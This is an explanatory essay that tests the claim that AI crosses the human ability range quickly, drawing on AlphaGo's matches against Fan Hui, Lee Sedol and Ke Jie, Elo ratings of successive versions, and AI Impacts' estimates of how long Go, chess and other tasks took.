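# The argument from AlphaGo to a narrow range of human ability

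## The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The argument from AlphaGo is that human ability, from the least able person to the most able, fills only a narrow band on the scale of possible ability, and that AI will therefore cross the band quickly. Its best-known evidence is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, and other writers around the web forum LessWrong concluded from the five months between the matches that the band is narrow.

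How much we can infer from the five months between the matches depends on how much stronger Lee Sedol was than Fan Hui and on how strong AlphaGo was at each match.

### Ranks, handicap stones and ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess.

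Someone who has just learned the rules starts at about 30 kyu, and kyu grades count down to 1 as the player improves. The next grade after 1 kyu is 1 dan, and amateur dan grades count up, usually to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. Among amateurs, a difference of one grade corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. A 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan amateur two stones should win about half the games.

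Professional grades are much closer together, a quarter to a third of a stone apart. The nominal gap between Fan Hui (2 dan) and Lee Sedol (9 dan) is therefore seven grades, or about two stones, while a beginner is about thirty-five stones below either of them. The real gap between Fan and Lee was probably larger, because 9 dan is the highest grade and the best 9-dan players are much stronger than ordinary ones.

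The Elo rating is a finer measure. It is a number computed from a player's results, and only the difference between two ratings means anything. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. In AlphaGo's matches White received 7.5 points in compensation for moving second, which rules out draws, so the expected score is simply the chance of winning. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Silver and colleagues equated one amateur dan grade with about 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning. (Their paper prints the formula with *e* where the version above has 10, but the 79% only comes out with 10. With *e* it would be 64%.)

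Ratings from different lists can't be compared directly. The European Go Federation's table puts a 2-dan professional at 2,730, while DeepMind took a rating of 2,908 for Fan Hui from another list and anchored its own scale to it. All the ratings below are on DeepMind's scale.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The best result from any other group was 44%.

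DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it toward the moves that won. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind also used the copy's games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The engineers had to take each of the 30 million training positions from a different game, because positions from a single game are so similar that an earlier version had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

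AlphaGo looked ahead using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which built up a tree of possible continuations one pass at a time. On each pass it moved down the tree, preferring moves that had done well and moves that the policy network favoured but the search had seldom tried. At the end of the branch it judged the position both with the value network and by playing a quick, crude game to the finish, and averaged the two results. It then used the average to update its evaluation of each move along the branch. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

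On a single machine, the policy network alone rated 1,517, and the full program, which added search, rated 2,890. The strongest commercial programs at the time, Crazy Stone and Zen, rated about 1,900, the level of a 6-dan amateur. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program four handicap stones. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines and was even stronger.

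### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan Hui had won the European championship three years running. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played AlphaGo twice a day in London. One game each day was formal, with an hour per player followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The other was informal and had only the overtime periods. Fan chose these conditions, and the two sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

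AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and Silver and colleagues noted that people had thought this was at least a decade away. Fan won two of the five informal games, one on the first day and one on the last. Five games of each kind are too few to tell whether the faster pace of the informal games helped him.

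The 5–0 score makes the program look further ahead of Fan than it was. AlphaGo won eight of their ten games overall, and DeepMind used all ten to calculate the program's rating. That rating, 3,140, is 232 points above Fan's, which implies that AlphaGo would win 79% of the time. This estimate is loose, because the 95% confidence interval for eight wins in ten games runs from about 50% to 94%.

### Lee Sedol, March 2016

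DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it announced the match together with the paper. Lee Sedol was due to play AlphaGo six weeks later, and nobody outside the company knew how much the program had improved since October. Go experts had found mistakes in its games against Fan. The Canadian AI researcher Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win, and Lee himself predicted that he would win by a landslide.

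Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles, more than anyone except Lee Chang-ho. Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March. Each player had two hours per game, plus three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. Every game ended in resignation. After the first game, the professional Cho Hanseung said AlphaGo was playing far better than it had against Fan.

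AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, winning 80% of the games, the same share it had won against Fan over ten games. If these scores are taken at face value, AlphaGo's improvement between the two matches was about equal to the gap in skill between Fan and Lee.

Lee was among the best players alive, but Ke Jie, a Chinese professional then aged 18, was ranked first in the world, and AlphaGo had not yet played him.

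### The ratings of successive versions

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper on a new program, AlphaGo Zero. They rated it alongside the older versions and named two of those after the men the programs had beaten.

| Version | Main results | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
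| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 of 60 online games, December 2016 to January 2017; beat Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee, the March program, is rated 595 Elo points above AlphaGo Fan, the October one. Its expected score against AlphaGo Fan is 1 / (1 + 10^(−595/400)), or about 97%, so it should lose about three games in a hundred.

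If a 4–1 result reflects a lead of about 240 points, the same arithmetic puts Lee near 3,500 on this scale. AlphaGo Fan, the October version, would then have been about 350 points below him and would have won about one game in nine. Because it rests on only five games, the estimate of Lee's rating could be off by a couple of hundred points, but it suggests that AlphaGo Fan would have lost in Seoul.

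The higher ratings may be inaccurate. They come from an internal tournament that allowed five seconds of thinking time per move, far less than in a match. Most of the games were between programs, and several of those programs were versions of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues added the results against Fan and Lee to tie the scale to human players, because without them AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The bias probably arises because a new version learns to exploit its predecessors' habits, and so beats them more often than it would beat an unrelated opponent of the same strength. The rating of AlphaGo Master didn't include any games against humans.

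### Master and Ke Jie

Master's results against humans are convincing evidence of its strength even without its rating. On 29 December 2016, an unknown player called Magister, later renamed Master, began beating professionals on a Go server at ten games a day. By 4 January it had moved to a second server and won all 60 of its games, including three against Ke Jie. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, then confirmed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. Sixty wins without a loss imply a true winning rate of at least about 95%, which puts Master at least about 500 rating points above its average opponent. Its opponents included many world champions.

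These were fast games, nearly all with 20 or 30 seconds a move, and that pace may suit a machine. But Ke Jie also lost all three long games he played against the program in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. This is weak evidence that the game was close, since AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

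DeepMind put Master three handicap stones above AlphaGo Lee. At 230 points per stone, the 1,119-point difference in the table would be nearly five stones. The bias from self-play may explain part of the mismatch. Strong players may also be better at keeping a small lead, which would make a stone worth more points near the top than among amateurs.

Some of Master's gain came from redesigning the neural network. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type, the residual network, added more than 600 points over the type in AlphaGo Lee, and that merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Master had both changes, as did AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. An early version of Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72. The rating in the table is for a larger version trained for 40 days. Silver and Hassabis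 (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave most of the credit to the new way of training.

Judging by these results, AlphaGo was weaker than Lee in October 2015, somewhat stronger than him in March 2016, and too strong for any human to beat by early January 2017, about fifteen months after it beat a 2-dan professional. The exact date it passed the best human is unknown because it did not play Ke Jie until the end of 2016.

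### What changed between October and March

DeepMind described the program that beat Fan Hui in a full technical paper. It described the version that beat Lee Sedol only nineteen months after the match, in a paragraph of the methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues wrote there that AlphaGo Lee was similar to AlphaGo Fan in most respects, and they listed the main differences.

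The most interesting change was in how DeepMind trained the value network. The October version had learned from games that the policy network played against itself without search. For the March version, DeepMind used fast games played by the whole of AlphaGo, including search, and repeated the procedure several times. As the program improved, it produced better training games, which improved it further. DeepMind also enlarged both networks from 192 to 256 filters per layer and trained them for longer. The program now ran on Google's own chips, which evaluated positions faster.

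The faster chips probably account for only a small part of the gain. When DeepMind tested the October program with 280 graphics processors instead of 176, its rating rose by 28 points. This evidence is indirect, and Silver and colleagues did not report how many of the 595 points came from each change. They also gave no ratings for versions between the two matches, so outsiders cannot tell whether the program improved steadily over the winter or in one or two jumps.

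They also did not say when work on the March version began, only that its training took several months. Some of that work may have started before the match against Fan Hui. AlphaGo was already stronger than Fan in October, so it must have passed his level earlier, on a date DeepMind has not given. Five months passed between the two matches DeepMind arranged, but the program could have taken more or less time than that to improve from Fan's level to Lee's.

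## The case that AI crosses the human range quickly

The argument is older than AlphaGo. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence in everyday life seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because other people are the only minds we deal with. He described a chart he often drew in lectures, a line with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The last two were close together, and the line continued far to the right.

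Yudkowsky thought the range of human intelligence was narrow because all humans share one brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few genetic "engine tweaks", but their brains are far more like each other than like a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky also doubted that Einstein was near the limit of what a mind can do. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and most of us struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's chart of intelligence in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right, in the region Yudkowsky had reserved for things like a computer the size of Jupiter.

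The chart has no units or dates, so it doesn't predict anything about AI without an assumed speed. In this argument, the human range runs from the village idiot to Einstein or, in Go, from a beginner to the best player. The crossing time is the calendar time between the first AI at the bottom of the range and the first AI above its top. If AI moves along Yudkowsky's line at a steady pace, it will take a long time to get from mouse to chimpanzee and very little time to get from village idiot to Einstein.

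Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, spelled out this step in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. Einstein needed no further evolution, only luck in the ordinary variation between people. Alexander therefore proposed a scale with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. An AI that gains two points a year would need fifteen years to get from rat to chimpanzee, but only five from village idiot to Einstein. On a scale with the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200, the same AI would need seventy years to get from village idiot to Einstein.

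The conclusion depends entirely on how far apart animals and humans are placed on the scale of intelligence, and biology doesn't determine those distances. Alexander assigns as many points to the step from chimpanzee to village idiot as to the step from rat to chimpanzee, although by his account the latter took evolution ten times as long. He returned to the problem in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), using a measure of brain size relative to body size that is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger by ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger by subtraction (five units against two). Alexander couldn't say which comparison was right.

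### The week in late January

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), Yudkowsky called human-level competence a "small and undistinguished region" of what is possible. He wrote the piece on Facebook after AlphaGo's second win over Lee Sedol and posted it while the program was winning the third game. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, republished it a few days later. Yudkowsky argued that an AI is nearly always far worse or far better than a human, and wrote that AI had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". He argued that AI spends less time near human level when a new method has more hardware and related research to draw on.

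Yudkowsky was reasoning from the match schedule and had no measurements of AlphaGo from January. DeepMind had set the date in advance instead of waiting until its program seemed just good enough to issue a challenge. The program would therefore be at Lee's level on that date only by coincidence, unless AI stays near human level for a long time.

A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. Suppose AlphaGo's rating rises by *r* points a month, and the match will be close if the rating is inside a band *b* points wide around Lee's. AlphaGo spends *b/r* months in the band. If the match could equally well have fallen at any time in a period of *T* months that includes the crossing, then

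chance of a close match = b / (r × T)

Fast progress makes this chance small, so a lopsided match is evidence of fast progress and a close one is evidence against it.

If a close match is one in which each player has at least a 40% chance of winning any game, AlphaGo's matches with Lee would have been close while its rating was within a band about 140 Elo points wide. AlphaGo gained 595 points between the two matches. If it gained them steadily, it improved by about 120 points a month, spent about five weeks in the band, and drew level with Lee, at his estimated rating of 3,500, in early January. "Late January" was therefore a reasonable guess, given how uncertain Lee's rating is. "A week" is too short unless much of the improvement came in one jump.

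The argument also assumes that the match date had nothing to do with AlphaGo's progress, which is doubtful. DeepMind could test its program whenever it liked, and it had good reason to choose a date by which it expected to be well ahead. A company that schedules matches this way will tend to win them easily even if its program improves slowly. On the other hand, Google announced the March match on 27 January, in the blog post *AlphaGo* (2016). If Yudkowsky's guess is right, DeepMind publicly committed to the match at about the time its program drew level with Lee, and was betting on further progress.

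### What the 4–1 score can tell us

Before the outcome of the first game was clear, Yudkowsky tweeted that he would be most surprised if the winner took only three of the five games. AlphaGo won four, so he was right, but the test was easy because, even if two players were equal, one of them would win 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of their matches.

The 4–1 score also counts against the idea that AlphaGo was far above Lee, since an equal player would be about three times as likely to win by that score as one who wins 99% of games. The probability of a 4–1 win is 16% for a player who wins 50% of games, 41% for one who wins 80%, and 5% for one who wins 99%.

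Yudkowsky added a note to the republished version of his post, warning that the fourth game had "at least partially invalidated" it. In that game, as Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee played a move that commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that there may be a wider "Kasparov Window" than he had thought, meaning a period in which a machine is superhuman in some respects but has flaws that a person can learn to exploit. He still didn't think AlphaGo was only slightly better than Lee, and described it as "superhuman with bugs".

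In Go, this period could have lasted as long as nine months, from Lee's win in March until Master began its unbeaten run at the end of December.

The commentary during the games doesn't help much in judging how far ahead AlphaGo was. In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a viewer recalled that Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, had expected Lee to win the first game until almost the end. Yudkowsky attributed this to AlphaGo ignoring the margin of victory and so letting Lee keep territory that didn't affect the result. He speculated that AlphaGo could have beaten Lee even after giving him a handicap stone. The ratings make this plausible but no more than that, because AlphaGo's estimated lead was worth roughly one stone, which would have made such a game about even.

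Using the week in January as evidence of a narrow human range has a more basic problem. That week is an estimate of how long AI was level with the best players, who occupy a single point at the top of the range. Any program that keeps improving will pass that point quickly, however long it took to get there.

### From the first professional to the last

Alexander's FAQ dates both the start and the end of AI's crossing of the human range in Go. He wrote that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and that one beat Lee in March 2016. He described this as going from never having won a professional game to "overwhelming world champion" in six months. The dates are correct, but "overwhelming" is too strong for a program that had just lost a game and had not yet played Ke Jie.

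The same passage contains a much longer crossing time. In 1997 a program called Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone handicap. Alexander wrote that, counting from there, programs took eighteen years to go from "dumber than children" to better than any human. He didn't give the child's rank, and a talented 11-year-old can beat most adults who play Go, so the passage doesn't show where in the human range Handtalk stood. But starting the count below professional level lengthened the crossing from six months to eighteen years. By 2017 Alexander had read the data that the research group AI Impacts had collected on slower crossings, and he called it "very convincing".

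The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used the episode again in *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to its view that advanced AI threatens to cause human extinction. MIRI wrote that in "the span of a year" AI went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

Whether this claim is accurate depends on what counts as a match. If a match is a series of games, a year overstates the time, because AlphaGo won its first match against a professional in October 2015 and never lost one afterwards. If a match is a single game, AlphaGo still lost one to Lee in March 2016, and the period is the fifteen months from October 2015 to the end of Master's unbeaten run. AlphaGo may have been capable of such a run earlier, so "a year" could be right here too. "The worst human professionals" is harder to defend, because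 Fan Hui was a three-time European champion and the record doesn't show how earlier programs would have done against the weakest professionals in an even game.

Both Alexander and MIRI start their accounts from "never won", which makes the change look larger than it was. A program slightly too weak to beat a professional has the same record of no wins as one that plays like a beginner. By the Elo formula, a program has to gain about 1,600 points to go from a 5% chance of beating Fan to a 95% chance of beating Lee, which is about seven amateur grades at 230 points per grade. A beginner starts about thirty-five stones below a professional, so most of the human range in Go lies below the point where these two accounts begin.

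### AlphaGo Zero's three days

AlphaGo Zero doesn't have this limitation. It started training with random moves, worse than any beginner's, and surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, so it crossed almost the whole human range in that time. The sample games that Silver and colleagues published show that after 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals, such as which groups of stones can survive. According to Discover magazine, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played three games a day for thirty years would play about 33,000, roughly 1/150 as many.

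Yudkowsky discussed the result in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). "Foom" is his word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's ability, and the debate was with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to be gradual and spread across many companies. Yudkowsky wrote that people had taken centuries to build up their knowledge of Go, and that DeepMind had discarded all of it and got a better player. He had mostly argued that AI would advance quickly once it could improve itself, but here a simpler design had been enough for a rapid advance. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He also admitted he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against its progress, so his view of the human range had not led him to expect what happened in Go.

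A good reply to the argument from AlphaGo Zero's three days of training is that they measure one training run, while a crossing time measures the progress of a whole field. Every program that learns from scratch passes through all the levels below its final one. Suppose researchers invent a method that reaches 10 kyu, then five years later a better one that reaches 1 dan, and ten years after that one that beats every human. Each program might train in three days, but the crossing from 10 kyu to superhuman would still have taken fifteen years, nearly all of it spent finding better methods. DeepMind could start AlphaGo Zero's three-day run only because it had already built and tested several earlier versions of AlphaGo.

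The training run is still relevant despite this reply. It shows that nothing about human-level Go was an obstacle to this method, which needed no new idea to get from beginner to professional or from professional to champion. If the first method that works at all in another field can also end up far above humans, AI will cross the whole human range in that field in a single training run. That didn't happen in Go, where earlier programs had stopped at the level of strong amateurs.

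### Four claims

The case for a quick crossing can conflate four claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false: that minds far more able than humans are possible, that human brains differ little from one another in design, that improving an AI from weak to strong human level takes little effort, and that this improvement takes little calendar time.

Master's unbeaten run is excellent evidence that Go can be played well above human level. But even in a game where that is possible, AI could take a century to get from beginner to champion.

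AlphaGo's results don't show whether human brains differ little in design. They probably do, compared with the brains of other species, but it doesn't follow that AI could cross the human range with little effort. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts pointed out that people with nearly identical brains perform very differently. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing, while someone scored 100. AI Impacts suggested harmful mutations as one cause, since new ones arise in every generation and some impair the brain. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the working machine was easy to build. Even a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy one. Alexander accepted that mutations might explain why people differ, but he thought they didn't resolve the main puzzle, because the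 gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still looked immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

AlphaGo offers some support for the claim that AI can cross the human range with little effort, though only for the range from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol. The March program's larger networks and better training games resemble Yudkowsky's "engine tweaks", and they were enough for it to beat Lee. It is unclear how much work these changes took, because DeepMind hasn't said how many people worked on them or what the computing cost.

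How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on the effort required and how much the field spends. Yudkowsky built this into his forecast. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and after AlphaGo's wins Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from one person to overpopulated in five months. He expected something similar with more general AI, where an exciting first result would bring a flood of money and computing power, then a much stronger system within months. The crossing would then be quick because the company was spending heavily, even if the work was hard. Conversely, a few programmers with slow computers can spend decades on something that a large company would finish in a few years, so a long crossing time doesn't prove that the human range is wide.

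## AI Impacts' finding that Go took decades

Katja Grace (2020) traced the progress of Go programs from the beginning in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for AI Impacts. The first Go program appeared in 1968, programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and they overtook the best humans in 2017. If the human range starts at a beginner, crossing it therefore took at least thirty years.

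### How Grace chose the dates

Albert Zobrist wrote the 1968 program for a thesis on pattern recognition. Grace didn't know how well it played. For 1987 she relied on her 2013 graph, which drew on estimates from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and from the Go wiki Sensei's Library. These estimates put programs above beginner level by 1987, but Grace couldn't tell when they had passed it. They can't have done so before 1968, so if the estimates are right, crossing the human range took between 30 and 49 years.

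Her reasoning for 2017 is more careful. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie that May don't prove that it was the better player, but AlphaGo Zero, announced in October, beat the May version 89–11. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points. If the May version could win at least 11% of its games against Ke Jie, it was no more than about 363 points below him, so AlphaGo Zero was at least his equal.

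That is a very safe assumption, because a player with an 11% chance of winning each game would win three in a row only about once in 750 attempts. A lead over a related program may shrink against humans, but this lead is large enough to allow for that. If anything, 2017 is late, since AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, and using that date would shorten the total by about a year.

The start date is much less certain. Fotland warned Grace that the early data is poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. This changed only when programs began to play on KGS, an internet Go server.

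### The child who played Handtalk

Some of the best evidence from the 1990s comes from the games behind Alexander's story of the 11-year-old. The Ing Foundation, which promoted Go from Taiwan, ran a yearly contest for programs. The winner then played three young humans, usually about 12 years old and ranked 5 or 6 dan amateur, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Fotland's website, Smart Games, lists a prize of NT$250,000 that Handtalk won in 1997, the same sum and year as in the FAQ.

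Fotland gives the handicap as ten moves and Alexander as eleven stones, but these are probably the same, because Black moves first even without a handicap and eleven stones therefore amount to ten extra moves. The 1995 prizes fit this reading, since Fotland lists them at fourteen and twelve moves and a contest report on computer-go.info lists them at fifteen and thirteen stones. In computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup*, the organisers described the opponents as "inseis", or apprentice professionals, and said they were often children. Alexander's child was almost certainly one of them.

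"Dumber than children" is therefore a poor description of Handtalk. It won two of its three games, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the inseis as 6 dan, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu. The same page equates the highest professional grade with 9 dan amateur, which is 38 stones above a 30-kyu beginner. At 6 kyu, Handtalk was already 24 stones above that beginner.

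The earlier prizes suggest steady progress. The program Goliath won with a seventeen-stone handicap in 1991, and Handtalk won with fifteen and then thirteen stones in 1995. If all the opponents were 6 dan, the best programs improved from about 12 kyu to 6 kyu in six years. No program won the next prize before the contest ended in 2001, and none came close to winning the top prize of NT$40 million (about US$1.6 million) for beating a leading professional in even games.

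But a program's rank depended heavily on who was playing it. Matthew Macfadyen gave Handtalk nine stones and won by 241 points, and in a *Software Review* (1997) he called its 4-kyu diploma from Japan optimistic. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, who was only 5 kyu, gave Handtalk twenty stones and still won. Gailly had the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but the list of human–computer games on computer-go.info gives more weight to the many games he had played to learn its weaknesses. That year Martin Müller, who had written a Go program himself, gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won by six points, according to *handicap 29 prize*.

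Taken literally, Gailly's win puts Handtalk at about 25 kyu, barely above a beginner. On this harsh reading, programs reached beginner level only in the 1990s and took about twenty years instead of thirty to cross the human range. They could hardly have crossed it much faster.

### From 9 kyu to 6 dan

The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the best program ranked at only about 9 kyu, three grades below the estimate for Handtalk nine years earlier. Programs probably hadn't got worse, since rating systems differ and the earlier estimate of 6 kyu may have been too generous. Progress was still slow, because Go programs couldn't make good use of faster processors between about 2000 and 2006. Then programmers adopted a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo later used, and extra computing power began to help again. The randomness in these programs' play also made their mistakes harder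 to exploit.

Progress was then rapid. In December 2010 John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur, settled a bet by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0. When he repeated the bet in January 2012, he lost 3–1 to Zen, which had reached about 5 dan in 2011. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a handicap of five stones and then with four.

Three years later, programs still needed about four stones to beat professionals. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, another 9-dan professional, lost to the program DolBaram at four stones but beat Crazy Stone at three. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, won even matches 3–1 against Crazy Stone in 2014 and against Zen in 2015.

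The six-month story leaves out this history. By early 2015 the best programs apart from AlphaGo were at about 5½ dan and had three or four of the 38 stones left to gain. They had never beaten a professional in an even game, but they were better than almost everyone who played Go. The years from 2012 to 2015 support the other side a little, because AlphaGo's improvement came after a period in which public results had hardly improved.

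### Six per cent of the range

The scale on computer-go.info also shows how small a part of the range lay between AlphaGo's two opponents. It sets a 1-dan professional equal to 6⅓ dan amateur and counts each further professional grade as a third of a stone. Fan Hui's 2 dan then becomes 6⅔ and Lee Sedol's 9 dan becomes 9, so

(9 − 6⅔) / 38 = 2⅓ / 38 ≈ 6%

The two ranks are 2⅓ stones apart, about 6% of the distance from a beginner to the top.

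This figure is based on the opponents' strength, and AlphaGo may not have been exactly as strong as either of them when it played. AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points between the matches. At the amateur rate of 230 points per stone, that is about 2.6 stones, or 7% of the range. DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which implies about 370 points per stone. At that rate, the gain would be 1.6 stones, or 4% of the range.

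The 38-stone range is approximate, because it assumes that a stone represents the same difference in skill at every level and ignores differences between national rating systems. Some people would call a 20-kyu player a beginner, which would shorten the range to 28 stones and raise the gap between Fan and Lee to 8% of it. Lee was also stronger than an ordinary 9-dan. None of these corrections would make the gap a large part of the range.

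Progress during the five months was still unusually fast. At a steady pace of 38 stones in thirty years, programs would gain one stone every nine or ten months and take about 22 months to gain 2⅓ stones. But even at the speed suggested by the two matches, they would have needed almost seven years to climb the entire range.

### Should the range start with a beginner?

A good reply to Grace is that the comparison shouldn't start with a beginner. Someone who learned the rules this morning plays badly for lack of practice, whatever their talent, and most of the 38 stones reflect differences in practice. Yudkowsky meant his line from the village idiot to Einstein to show differences in ability. A fairer test would measure how far apart people would be if they all trained hard.

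One LessWrong commenter guessed that the average person could reach a few amateur dan with practice, and that an unusually bad player would still be about ten stones weaker than the best after long training. The commenter also guessed that doubling the size of the neural network adds about one stone of strength at the level of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, a gain of ten stones would take ten doublings, or a network about a thousand times as large.

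The guess about the average person may be too generous, since most club players never reach dan level, though few of them train hard. The rule about doubling comes from very strong programs and may not hold for players ten stones weaker. If both guesses are right, the range is much narrower than Grace's, but a thousandfold increase is still large. By comparison, the wider networks that DeepMind built between the matches against Fan and Lee were less than twice the size of the old ones.

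Programs took an estimated six to ten years to cross this narrower range, which starts ten stones below the top, at about 2 kyu. The best program was at about 9 kyu in August 2006. By December 2009 Zen could win one game in four against an established 5-dan on KGS, which suggests that it was well past 2 kyu. Programs therefore entered the range between those dates, and they passed the top of it in 2016 or early 2017.

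Both six to ten years and Grace's thirty are much longer than five months, but they answer different questions. The shorter time is more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, which is about the ability people are born with. Grace's is better for estimating how long programs will be better than novices but worse than experts.

### Other games and ImageNet

Go isn't an unusual case among those AI Impacts studied. AI Impacts (2020) published five crossing times in the same month.

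| Task | Human range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

An older page by AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to cross the human range, but it started at an Elo rating of 1300, well above a beginner's 800. Chess programs also kept improving for at least fourteen years after they overtook the best humans, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. This supports Yudkowsky's view that human champions are nowhere near the limit, even though programs took half a century to catch them.

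The figure for StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, is less certain. Korzekwa (2020) dated beginner-level play to 1998, the year the game came out, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series, so the win doesn't show that AlphaStar was superhuman. How it compared with humans also depends on whether it was allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

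ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs have to sort into categories, is the only case in which AI crossed the human range in just a few years. The range starts much higher than in the games. An "untrained" person hasn't studied ImageNet's categories but has been recognising objects since infancy, so the range is more like one in Go that starts at a few dan than one that starts at 30 kyu. ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that AI crosses wide human ranges quickly, though it suggests that a short crossing is normal once training is taken out of the comparison.

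The quiz show Jeopardy! shows the same problem as AlphaGo. AI took two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from a beginner was at least four times as great, which would mean that AI took a decade or more to cross the whole human range. That guess relied on results from other games, so it isn't independent evidence that AI crosses the range slowly.

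AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its examples were board games and that general intelligence might behave differently, partly because it may depend less on training. The point about training is the same as the objection about beginners, which applies to every game in the table.

### Differences between people

AI Impacts did not think that differences between people could settle the matter, because we should expect large differences no matter how hard it is to build a better mind. For example, the number of harmful mutations people carry depends on how often these mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly natural selection acts against them, not on how hard it is to improve on a healthy brain.

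Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. So neither the similarity of human brains, which Yudkowsky cites, nor the spread of human ability, which his critics cite, shows how quickly AI will cross the human range. AI Impacts thought the causes of the differences between people would be more informative. For example, if people became much cleverer when their brains spent more energy on thinking, that would suggest that making an AI larger brings big gains.

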